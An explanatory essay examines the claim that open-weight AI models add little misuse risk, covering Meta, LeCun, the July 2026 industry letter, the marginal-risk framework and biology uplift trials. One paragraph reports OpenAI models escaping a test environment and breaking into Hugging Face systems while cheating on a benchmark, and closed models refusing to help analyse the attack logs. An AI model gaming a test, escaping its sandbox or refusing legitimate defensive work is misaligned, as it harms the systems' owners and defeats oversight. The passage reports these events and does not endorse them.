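# The argument that open-weight AI models add little misuse risk

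## Open-weight models and the advocates who call their added risk low

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Meta's Llama models are the best-known American examples, and most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight too. A closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, stays on servers that its developer or a partner controls. People use it through an app or an API, which lets one program send requests to another.

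Since about 2023, developers, researchers and governments have argued over how much published weights help people who want to cause harm, whether by writing scam emails, breaking into networks or preparing a biological attack. Many advocates of open release say the weights help very little, because such people already have web search, existing hacking tools and closed models. The careful version of this argument is about marginal risk, which is the misuse risk a release adds beyond a stated baseline of what attackers could use without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a six-step method for assessing marginal risk. Most of its 25 authors worked at universities and non-profits, and a few worked at Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub and Mozilla AI. They found too little research to settle the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse,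 though much of the public argument since then has been more confident.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A model's weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts until the model does its task well. Anyone with the file of weights and enough computer memory can run the model. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released on October 15, 2026, has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it runs on two desktop computers.

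With a closed model, every request passes through the developer's machines, so the developer can use safeguards such as filtering requests and answers, keeping logs, banning accounts or withdrawing the model. The developer can also train the model to refuse harmful requests. A downloaded model has only these trained refusals, and a user can undo them by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further to change its behaviour or skills. The user pairs harmful requests with compliant answers and trains the model on the pairs until it stops refusing. Kapoor and colleagues point out that closed models have a similar weakness when their developers let customers fine-tune them, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5. The developer still runs that training, however, and can stop offering it.

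Most advocates use the phrase "open source" loosely. In software, it implies a licence that lets people use the code for any purpose, but an open-weight release may limit use and leave out the training data or code. Meta released one of its 2026 models under a free software licence and another under a licence with restricted commercial terms. The difference hardly matters for misuse, since a criminal can ignore a licence.

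Kapoor and colleagues list five properties that distinguish open models, and they derive both the benefits and the risks of openness from that list. One property is broader access, even where a developer tries to restrict it. Meta intended the first LLaMA for approved researchers in early 2023, but within about a week people were sharing the files publicly. The expertise required and the cost of hardware still keep some people from using open models. Open models are also easier to customise. Users can fine-tune a model, prune it (remove parts that contribute little) or quantise it (store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine).

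The third property is local use. A hospital can run the model on its own hardware without sending patient data to anyone, and a fraudster can use it just as privately. A developer also cannot withdraw a release. It can stop offering the download, but existing copies keep working and people can share them. The last property is weak monitoring. By default, a developer cannot see how the model is used on a personal computer, a rented cloud machine or a specialised hosting service, though a hosting service knows which models it runs and could agree to watch for abuse.

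Releasing a model's weights does not make it more capable, but it does make a mistaken risk estimate harder to correct. A company that underestimates the risk of a closed model can tighten its filters the next day, while one that underestimates the risk of an open model can only be more careful with its next release. This is the core of the objection that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, makes to releasing the weights of dangerous models. An estimate of low added risk therefore has to hold for as long as the weights remain useful to anyone, not just on release day.

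### The argument and two claims often mixed with it

Advocates seldom set their argument out in steps. Put together from their statements, it runs roughly like this:

1. People who want to misuse AI have substitutes for a new open-weight model: web search, existing tools and earlier open-weight models.
2. They misuse closed models too, because the safeguards on those models sometimes fail.
3. Defenders gain from the release as well as attackers.
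4. So the release adds little misuse risk.

The claims about substitutes and closed models both describe the baseline, and both are matters of degree. A substitute has to be about as good and as cheap for the same attacker. A search engine may be enough for someone who wants to know how a toxin works but nearly useless to someone who wants working attack code. Similarly, a closed model that a patient expert can trick is not much use to a beginner who loses their account on the second try.

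The claim about defenders concerns the balance of harm rather than what attackers can do. It could be true even if open weights helped attackers a great deal, as long as they helped defenders more and defenders acted in time.

The conclusion that open-weight models add little misuse risk is comparative, so it can be true of a very dangerous model if something equally dangerous is already available. People assert it with very different strength, from "measurements show that the added risk is low" to the much weaker "nobody has shown that it is high". For most kinds of misuse, Kapoor and colleagues supported only the weaker claim.

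Advocates make two other claims in the same speeches and letters. The first is that current models are not dangerous at all, which would make comparison with a baseline unnecessary. That claim will be false once a model can do serious damage, though the argument that open release adds little risk might still hold. The second is that openness is worth its risks because it keeps a few companies or governments from controlling a decisive technology. Someone could believe this while granting that open release adds a lot of risk, so evidence about misuse cannot refute it alone, and arguments for it are not evidence that misuse risk is low. Kapoor and colleagues separated these questions when they wrote that their risk method was not a complete guide to release decisions, since it has no way of weighing benefits against risks.

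### Meta and Mark Zuckerberg

The plainest statement of the substitutes claim from a major developer is "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", a letter that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published in July 2024 when the company released Llama 3.1. He reasoned that models learn from information already on the internet, so the starting point for judging harm should be whether a model helps a bad actor more than what that person could quickly find with Google or another search engine. He made a different argument about hostile states, which he said are good at espionage and would steal the weights of closed models anyway, so keeping models closed would mostly disadvantage everyone else.

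Comparing a model with a search engine is a meaningful test because a model could fail it. The test suited the models of 2024, which mainly answered questions, but it suits models built to carry out long software tasks much less well, because a search engine cannot write a program, run it and fix the errors. Zuckerberg also made his support for open release conditional. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that Meta would not release a model openly if its capabilities changed in kind and release no longer seemed responsible.

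A year later, Meta's official position allowed for withholding some models. In *Personal Superintelligence*, dated July 30, 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The statement does not compare open models with search or anything else attackers have. It is mostly about giving individuals power, which belongs to the balance-of-power claim.

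In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated August 10, 2026, Zuckerberg asks the reader to imagine one person with superhuman hacking skill, who could break into almost anything, and then a world where everyone has that skill and uses it to harden their systems. He expects defenders to stay ahead because they will have more computing power and so get more out of the same models. He thinks the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

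He is more tentative about biological and chemical weapons. He notes that people have been able to synthesise harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so on a significant scale, perhaps because they lacked a financial motive. Given how few precedents there are, he calls for humility and proposes that if harmful examples begin to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". That plan is workable for a closed model, but for open models the adjustment would affect only those not yet released, and he offers no answer to this problem in the essay.

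Meta's practice has been more cautious than the essay. It resumed open releases that August with Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers, and followed with Muse Spark Open in October, but kept its more advanced system, Muse Wonder, closed. Alexandr Wang, speaking for the company, explained that for reasons of security and performance, Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, citing Bloomberg). This does not flatly contradict Zuckerberg, since selling access to a closed model is different from hoarding it. Still, if open release added little risk at every level of ability, security would be no reason to hold the best model back.

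Meta said it gave the model it did release extra safety training because open weights carry their own considerations, and that the model met the thresholds in the company's internal risk framework. The announcement does not compare the model with what attackers could already download, though such a comparison would have helped Meta. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by some margin but still behind Chinese models released months earlier, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3. Attackers could therefore already get a strong open-weight model in October 2026 without Meta's release.

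That is about the strongest form of the substitutes claim, but each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a long series of releases can add a great deal of risk even if each adds little to the one before. The first developer to release a model at a new level of ability also cannot point to a comparable predecessor.

### Yann LeCun

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, led AI research at Meta through the Llama years and now chairs AMI Labs. People often cite him for the view that open models add little risk, but most of his statements support a different view.

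LeCun came closest to making this argument when he signed the "Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness", which Mozilla organised in October 2023. Its signers granted that people can abuse open models, but replied that the same is true of proprietary technology and argued that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They were combining the claim about closed models with a version of the claim about defenders. LeCun's more memorable line from his time at Meta was that today's AI is less intelligent than a house cat, as he told *The Wall Street Journal* in October 2024. He was responding to fears that AI would threaten humanity, so the remark belongs with the harmlessness claim.

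His 2026 statements are largely about power. At the United Nations Open Source Week in June, he warned that a few proprietary systems from the American West Coast and China would soon mediate people's dealings with all digital information, harming languages, cultures and democracy. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward*, reported his proposal that countries that cannot afford their own frontier models train a shared one, exchanging model parameters while keeping their data at home. Here he argues for openness on grounds of sovereignty, without addressing how much a release would help a criminal.

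In October, LeCun called Amodei "deluded" and "crazy" over his warnings about AI risk. *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he attacked Amodei's motives in November. LeCun wrote that Amodei had been exaggerating the dangers since GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, so that governments would outlaw open models and Amodei would stay in control. He compared this to the Ottoman Empire banning the printing press for Arabic.

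The October remarks come closest to the harmlessness claim, and the November remarks combine it with the balance-of-power claim. Neither compares an attacker who has open weights with one who does not. Amodei also disputed the charge about a ban, writing in July 2026 that Anthropic had never advocated one. The company instead asks for mandatory safety tests on sufficiently capable models, both open and closed.

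### Andreessen Horowitz and the July 2026 letter

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, including Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models. When the White House issued an executive order on AI in autumn 2023, the firm joined a letter to President Biden defending open-source AI, and its partner Martin Casado argued that only open source could keep software both safe and free from monopoly. In written evidence to a House of Lords inquiry the same year, the firm claimed that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem, meaning that people could now see why a model gives the answers it does. That was wrong in 2023, and researchers still cannot fully explain how a large model works.

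In 2024 the firm's main theme was competition. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, described how large companies get governments to write rules that new entrants cannot meet, and called bad policy the greatest threat to start-ups. That summer a16z campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and face lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Opponents objected that a developer cannot control what strangers do with downloaded weights, so liability would fall most heavily on open releases. The objection may well have been fair about liability, but it fits oddly with the claim of low added risk because it starts from the same loss of control that worries critics of open weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

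The advocates' fullest joint statement is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter dated July 24, 2026, that NVIDIA published with 25 signers. The signers included Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral, Mozilla, Palantir, the Linux Foundation and the security company CrowdStrike. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* that Washington was then debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models, especially Kimi K3.

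More companies signed over the following weekend, including Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signers by August 2. Microsoft's copy of the letter lists about 270, including Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

Most of the letter is about economic access, competition and customers' control over their own systems. On safety, the signers write that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that a handful of closed models would be single points of failure. They also argue that defenders facing attackers with advanced AI need models of comparable ability, and that many outside teams will find flaws that a single developer misses. The letter does not make the comparison with web search that was central to Zuckerberg's case in 2024.

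The signers acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because nobody can control weights after release and modified versions are hard to trace. If a risk is distinct to open weights, closed models do not already pose it, so releasing weights adds some risk. The letter contains no estimate of how much. The signers ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which means that governments should not restrict release until someone shows that the added risk is high. This is a defensible view of regulation, but it does not show that the risk is low.

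NVIDIA took a stronger position three days later, when it launched an alliance for open models in security. In a blog post quoted in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, it acknowledged that people can strip safeguards from open models or use them for cyberattacks, but described those risks as "not unique to open systems". That description is hard to reconcile with the word "distinct" in the letter NVIDIA had just signed.

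An incident that same month gave the advocates their best example. Models from OpenAI, a closed developer, escaped a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, while trying to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so its staff used open models they could run themselves. This is one case, and no human attacker was choosing between an open and a closed model, so it supports the claim that open models help defenders much better than the claim that they add little to what attackers can get.

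### Commercial interests

Both sides stand to gain from the policies they favour. Axios noted that NVIDIA sells more chips when there are more models, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn their revenue from access to models that only they hold. Investors in start-ups benefit when those start-ups can build on free weights. Meta also has a regulatory interest in Europe. Constantin (2026) observed in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* that the AI Act's open-source exemption rewards opening a weaker model and keeping the strongest one closed. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future told reporters that Zuckerberg was right about open-source AI, but that only Meta would gain if everyone used Meta's systems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026).

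Interests like these are a reason to check everyone's evidence closely, but they do not settle whether the argument is right. They also do not predict positions very well. OpenAI, for example, makes its money from closed models and signed the letter within days.

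## How marginal risk is defined and assessed

Kapoor and colleagues give no formula for marginal risk, but their definition amounts to a subtraction:

*marginal risk = risk with the release − risk under the baseline*

An example with invented figures shows how much the second term matters. Suppose an attacker trying to break into a company succeeds in 2% of attempts with web search alone, 5% with a closed model, and 5.8% with an open-weight model released last year. A developer then publishes a new model that raises the success rate to 6%.

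| Baseline | Success under the baseline | Success with the new model | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 2% | 6% | 4 points |
| Closed model | 5% | 6% | 1 point |
| Earlier open-weight model | 5.8% | 6% | 0.2 points |

All three answers are correct, so a critic can truthfully say that the attacker does three times as well with the new model as with a search engine, and the developer that the release barely changed anything. The relevant baseline for any one attacker is the best tool that attacker can use. Comparison with last year's open model is the easiest test for a developer to pass, and comparison with web search is the hardest, because a model that adds little to search also adds little to anything better than search.

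Success rates also don't measure how often people try. If the success rate rises from 5% with the closed model to 6% with the new one, 1,000 attempts a year would produce 60 successes instead of 50. If attempts also double to 2,000, because nobody can ban the attackers' accounts, successes rise to 120.

If the baseline moves with every release, twenty releases that each add 0.2 percentage points would take the attacker from 2% to 6%, and each developer could say that its own model made almost no difference. *marginal risk is bs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a developer can meet any limit on marginal risk by releasing models in smaller steps. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that standards could also fall suddenly if one company lowers its safeguards and many others follow. Companies often don't make clear which baseline they are using. *Distinguishing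 Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about whether the baseline is a world without modern AI or one that includes the riskiest models already available.

One remedy is to fix the baseline at, say, the technology of 2023. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that a fixed baseline gives developers a clear benchmark but could handicap them if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. A fixed baseline also measures the total risk added since that date, and refusing the twentieth release would not remove the 3.8 points that the first nineteen added. The moving baseline is right for a decision about one model, while the running total matters more for a policy on the whole series, so a careful assessment needs both.

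### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system, how they would do it and what obstacles they would face. An analyst applies the steps to one misuse vector at a time.

1. Threat identification. The analyst names the misuse vector, describes how someone would carry it out, and says who that person is and what resources they have. People often discuss "cybersecurity risk" as a single thing, although writing malware and finding flaws in software are separate activities, and a lone hacker works differently from a state agency. If the threat stays vague, evidence about one of these passes for evidence about another.
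2. Existing risk. The analyst estimates how much of this harm happens without open models. Scammers and propagandists were busy long before anyone released Llama, and an analyst who skips this step will blame the model for their earlier work.
3. Existing defences. These include spam filters, moderation by platforms and criminal law. A model that writes thousands of phishing emails does little damage if filters stop them, and the filters work whether a person or a model wrote the text. This step keeps the analyst from treating harmful output as if it were harm.
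4. Evidence of marginal risk. Only now does the analyst ask what open models add. Some uses duplicate what is already there, as when a model repeats facts about a pathogen from Wikipedia. Others are new, or produce so much material that existing defences cannot cope. If the baseline is a closed release, the analyst also has to check how well its safeguards work instead of assuming that closed means safe.
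5. Ease of defending against new risk. Defenders adapt, sometimes with the help of open models, so a snapshot of today's defences can overstate the lasting danger. An analyst can also err the other way, by counting on a defence that nobody has built or paid for.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions. The analyst writes down what the conclusion depends on, such as a forecast of how capable models will become or how cheap they will be to run. Without that list, people go on citing an estimate after the conditions behind it have changed.

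The six steps list what an analyst should examine, but *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) points out that they set no exact criteria for the assessment. Two people could complete them and still disagree about whether an added risk of 0.2 percentage points is acceptable. The steps on existing risk and existing defences also use a world with no open models as the baseline, so by default the method measures the risk added by open models as a class. In the invented example, that is 1 percentage point, the rise from 5% with a closed model to 6%, although blocking the newest release would prevent only 0.2.

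### The review of seven studies

Kapoor and colleagues picked one earlier study for each of seven misuse vectors and checked it against the six steps. Six of the seven studies were incomplete, with the largest gaps in the evidence that open models add to existing risk.

| Misuse vector | Evidence of added risk | What the study left out |
|---|---|---|
| Spear-phishing (scam emails tailored to the recipient) | None | Whether open models help scammers get past protections in email services and operating systems |
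| Malware | None | Any incident involving an open model, and any comparison with the web or closed models |
| Disinformation | None | Whether the content works on real audiences, and what it costs to spread |
| Biological attack | None | Comparison with information online, and the weaknesses of closed models' safeguards |
| Voice-cloning scams | Partial | Most of the direct comparison with closed models and other technologies |
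| Non-consensual intimate imagery | Partial | Comparison with closed models and Photoshop, and existing defences |
| Child sexual abuse material | Full | Nothing the framework asks for |

The disinformation study, by Musser (2023), found that language models make propaganda cheaper to write. The reviewers gave it no credit for showing added risk, because writing is probably the cheap part of an influence campaign. The people running a campaign also have to maintain accounts and avoid moderators, and the study did not include the cost of that work.

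Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff (2023) wrote the only study to cover all six steps, and they found that open models did add risk. Less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they examined was photorealistic and computer-generated, so existing risk from such images was low, but they traced most of the computer-generated material to Stable Diffusion, a family of openly released image models. They described how users had disabled its watermarking, and examined possible defences and the shortcomings of each. Their finding doesn't tell us much about phishing or malware, since image generation has its own tools and defences, but the study shows that a researcher can carry out the full analysis.

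Kapoor and colleagues caution that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but cannot on its own demonstrate added risk. By the same reasoning, it cannot show that the added risk is low. Kapoor and colleagues did not require the studies they selected to compare open models with anything else, so several fell short of a standard that they had not been designed to meet. The seven hand-picked studies are also too few to represent the literature.

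### Finding software flaws and faking intimate images

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues analyzed two kinds of misuse, calling both analyses preliminary. They judged the marginal risk to be low for automated vulnerability detection, which means using software to find flaws in other software. Attackers already had fuzzers, which feed a program large amounts of malformed input until it fails, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing break-ins. Defenders could run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw did not expose everything.

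The authors knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated this work with an open model. Sellers on the dark web advertised such tools, but it was unclear whether open models powered them. Closed models were not clearly safer. The authors gave ChatGPT and Llama 2 a piece of code containing a recently disclosed flaw, and both models spotted it. One example does not establish how reliably the models find flaws, but a provider that receives such a request cannot easily tell whether it comes from an attacker or from the programmer who has to fix the code.

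The low rating rests partly on the absence of known cases and partly on three assumptions that the authors state: defenders would keep better access to the best detection tools, they would invest in using them, and the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Defenders have a lasting advantage in being able to see their own source code and logs, but their lead in tools is less secure. Once a developer publishes weights, attackers can have the same model on the same day, so defenders stay ahead only if they have stronger closed models or put the open one to work faster. The authors made their assumptions about models that could find a bug in a pasted snippet, and the tests of hacking ability that researchers ran in 2026 are directly relevant to whether those assumptions still hold.

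For non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of real people altered or generated without their consent, the same six steps led to the opposite result. This harm also existed before open models. People had long used Photoshop for it, and one Telegram bot built on earlier techniques had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open image models made it possible to fine-tune on a particular person, and once somebody shares the tuned model, others need no skill to use it. Developers of closed image models can block such requests, whereas users of open ones easily get around the safeguards. The paper cites several real incidents with identifiable victims.

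They thought the available defences were weak. Many of these models run on a phone or a laptop, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible. They considered it feasible and warranted for platforms to remove the images and the specially tuned models, but people can move to anonymous or encrypted channels. Better safeguards on future models would not help with the ones already released. They concluded that open models pose considerable marginal risk here. This conclusion, too, is about open image models as a class. One more such model might add little risk now, because the earlier ones have already added so much.

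### Insufficient evidence and the burden of proof

For most misuse vectors, the paper's main finding is that the evidence is insufficient, not that the risk is low. If nobody has done the comparison, the evidence can't show whether the added risk is tiny or large.

Some advocates claim only what the evidence supports. When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for public comments on open weights in 2024, GitHub replied that the available evidence of marginal risk "does not substantiate government restrictions", which means only that nobody had yet shown enough risk to justify them. The software company Databricks made a stronger claim, that the benefits of open models substantially outweigh their marginal risks, even for the most capable models. Supporting that claim requires estimates of both the benefits and the risks, and for most misuse vectors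 there was no estimate of the risks.

When the evidence is this thin, policy depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Those who would place it on governments and critics can point out that no developer can prove a model will never help anyone do harm, so requiring such proof would amount to a ban. Testing is also expensive, and Meta can afford far more of it than a university laboratory. Blocking a model would immediately deprive researchers and small companies of its benefits, to prevent a harm that might never have happened. Kapoor and colleagues object to developer liability on the same grounds as the opponents of SB 1047, and they want policymakers to justify liability rules before imposing them.

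One argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that only the developer and its chosen partners have the model before release, so outsiders cannot produce the evidence that critics would need. NTIA acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might emerge only after release, when nobody can recall the models. A government that waits for demonstrated harm will therefore always be too late to prevent the first case. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and the risk in context, instead of treating openness as a goal in itself.

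The two positions are closer than they look if "demonstrated safety" means a decent comparison rather than a guarantee. A developer can remove its model's refusals, test it against tools that attackers already have, and publish the result. OpenAI did something close to this for gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares the model with existing closed models and with three open ones, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Asking for such a test addresses the complaint that nobody can prove a negative, but not the complaint about cost, which is a good reason to exempt models clearly weaker than those already available. The severity of the harm should also matter, because society can watch a new kind of email scam spread and respond to it, but a pandemic weapon would do too much harm for that approach.

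### Limits that the authors admit

The method of Kapoor and colleagues provides no way to weigh benefits against risks, and it leaves out what society loses when a developer decides not to release a model. It also covers only known kinds of misuse, since an analyst cannot identify a threat that nobody has thought of. This limitation matters more when a release cannot be undone. Kapoor and colleagues also exclude, as speculative, scenarios in which AI systems themselves seize control.

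An assessment also cannot make anyone act on it. For example, reducing fake intimate imagery would require the developers of open image models to coordinate with social media companies and sites such as CivitAI, where people share customised models. Following the six steps can show that this coordination is needed, but each company can still leave the work to the others.

### Official use since 2024

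NTIA based its July 2024 report to the White House on marginal risk, which it defined more strictly than Kapoor and colleagues did. A risk counts only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from search engines, other technologies and smaller AI models, and additional to the risk from weights already released. In the invented example, only the 0.2 points would meet all three conditions.

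NTIA found marginal risks hard to assess on the evidence it had. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes its view that quantifying marginal risks and benefits is "extremely difficult", even for someone who could predict a model's performance perfectly. NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence and monitor open models, but not restrict them for now. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, accurately summarised the conclusion as a finding that there was not enough evidence to justify restrictions. In effect, NTIA put the burden of proof on those who would restrict release. It also warned that distributing an unsafe open model is not wise just because equally unsafe systems exist, so even a well-supported finding of low marginal risk would not settle whether to release a model.

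The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by an international group of experts, described a "high-level consensus" that marginal risk was the right way to evaluate openness, but added that most current research did not evaluate the marginal risk of open models. As a partial answer to the problem of small increases adding up, it said companies or regulators should first set a stable limit on the total risk they will tolerate, then compare each increase with that limit. A developer could not evade such a limit by taking smaller steps, though someone would still have to choose the limit and measure the total risk.

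A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) was more reserved about marginal risk. It calls the concept "one approach", describes the estimates as complex and dependent on context, and repeats that small increases in risk can compound. It also states that developers should not release open-weight models without evaluating their risks, including what the models can do after someone has fine-tuned away the safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the added risk of open models over closed ones as unclear, citing the 2024 paper.

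*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing a model with a baseline as part of testing before release. The social enterprise Concordia AI wrote it with Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI), the developer of GLM-5.3. The recommended level of scrutiny depends on how the model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would need the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring, while one well below them would need only lighter checks. This is practical, but a model can trail the best closed models and still be far better than anything attackers could previously download.

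Tse and colleagues also write that most current evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models. They cite the January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* for this, rather than new evidence of what developers were doing in 2026.

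## What attackers can already get from the web and from closed models

Researchers have tested the web-search baseline most carefully in biology. In a typical trial, one group gets the internet and another gets the internet plus a language model. Any difference in their results is the model's uplift, or how much using it improves a person's ability to do a harmful task.

### Biology trials against web search

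Kapoor and colleagues cited two such studies, both from early 2024. At RAND, an American policy research institute, Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked twelve teams of three to plan a biological attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two others also had a language model. Expert graders found no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without a model, and both kinds had major flaws. At OpenAI, Patwardhan and colleagues gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students written tasks on the stages of creating a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

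These studies were reasonable support for saying that nobody had shown a large effect, but poor support for saying there was none, since twelve teams can reveal only a very big difference. The RAND teams also struggled with models that refused to answer, a problem that someone using an open-weight model with its refusals removed would not have.

Later trials, which tested planning, found a larger benefit from using a model. In 2025, before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave novices two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with the internet alone, although each group had only about ten people. Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards against weapons misuse and described them as a precaution. In 2026, it reported in its safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview that biologists with doctorates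 averaged 0.64 out of 1 on biological planning tasks with a model's help and 0.37 without it, but that even the best plans were not fully viable.

A plan on paper still has to work in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. In the study, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a laboratory attempting five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to use only the internet. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous answers switched off.

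In a laboratory trial, four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. This is the best laboratory evidence for the claim that models add little to what people can get from the web, but it is much less conclusive than it looks. The designers had expected about 19% of people to succeed without models and 40% with them. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

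Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that models made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The models could have slightly hindered novices or more than doubled their success rate, but an enormous effect is unlikely. People with models also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Of those with models, 69% kept cells alive and growing to the required standard, compared with 55% of those without.

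One explanation for the small effect is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing laboratory work and can't easily learn from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another explanation when they and their colleagues analysed the participants' conversations with the models. The models had often given bad advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments, while a 2026 model recommended the right ones. The barrier was therefore partly the quality of mid-2025 models, and later models are better. Better advice might not lead to better results in the lab, so only a new trial could show how much difference it makes. The skill barrier may also be lower than it sounds. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory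 skills.

Models already help people much more than web search does on work that can be done entirely at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without models on three of the four sets that had expert scores, though this comparison may favor the novices because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so more skilled users would probably have gained more.

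Zuckerberg's test from 2024 was whether a model helps a bad actor more than a search engine would. Models now clearly do for analysis and planning, but the evidence on hands-on laboratory work is inconclusive. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, draws the same contrast and also reports that AI agents outperformed the median expert at designing DNA fragments and at automating laboratory tasks. If machines take over more of the laboratory work, a novice's lack of skill will be less of an obstacle to misuse.

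### Whether results for closed models apply to open ones

Hong's participants used only closed models, and the main models in Zhang's study were closed too. Whether the findings apply to open-weight models depends on how the two kinds of model compare in safeguards and abilities.

The difference in safeguards matters little for the laboratory trial because the researchers had switched off the filters, which put their participants in much the same position as someone running an open-weight model without refusals. The models' abilities are harder to compare. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites estimates that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months. If so, the best open models of late 2026 should be at least as capable as the closed models that Hong's participants used in the summer of 2025. However, this is an inference from general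 ability, and an open model could still be weaker at biology.

There is some direct evidence that open models can provide the relevant information. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* tested the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B alongside ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all released in 2024. All three gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. But the researchers held the conversations themselves and had no comparison group, so the study didn't measure how much a novice would gain from the models.

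Uplift over web search also doesn't measure the risk that a new release adds, because attackers can already use closed models and earlier open ones. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a trial in which 527 teams tested how much an unreleased model helped with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and its baseline too was internet access. A model could show a large uplift in such a trial and still add little risk when released, if existing models already give similar help.

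### Documented misuse of closed models

Closed models clearly help attackers. Anthropic has published some of the most detailed accounts, including reports in August and November 2025. Its most recent, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026. The table also includes a figure for sexualised images that people made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that figure by extrapolating from a sample.

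| Misuse | Closed model | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft and extortion, disclosed August 2025 | Claude | At least 17 organisations, with some ransom demands above $500,000 |
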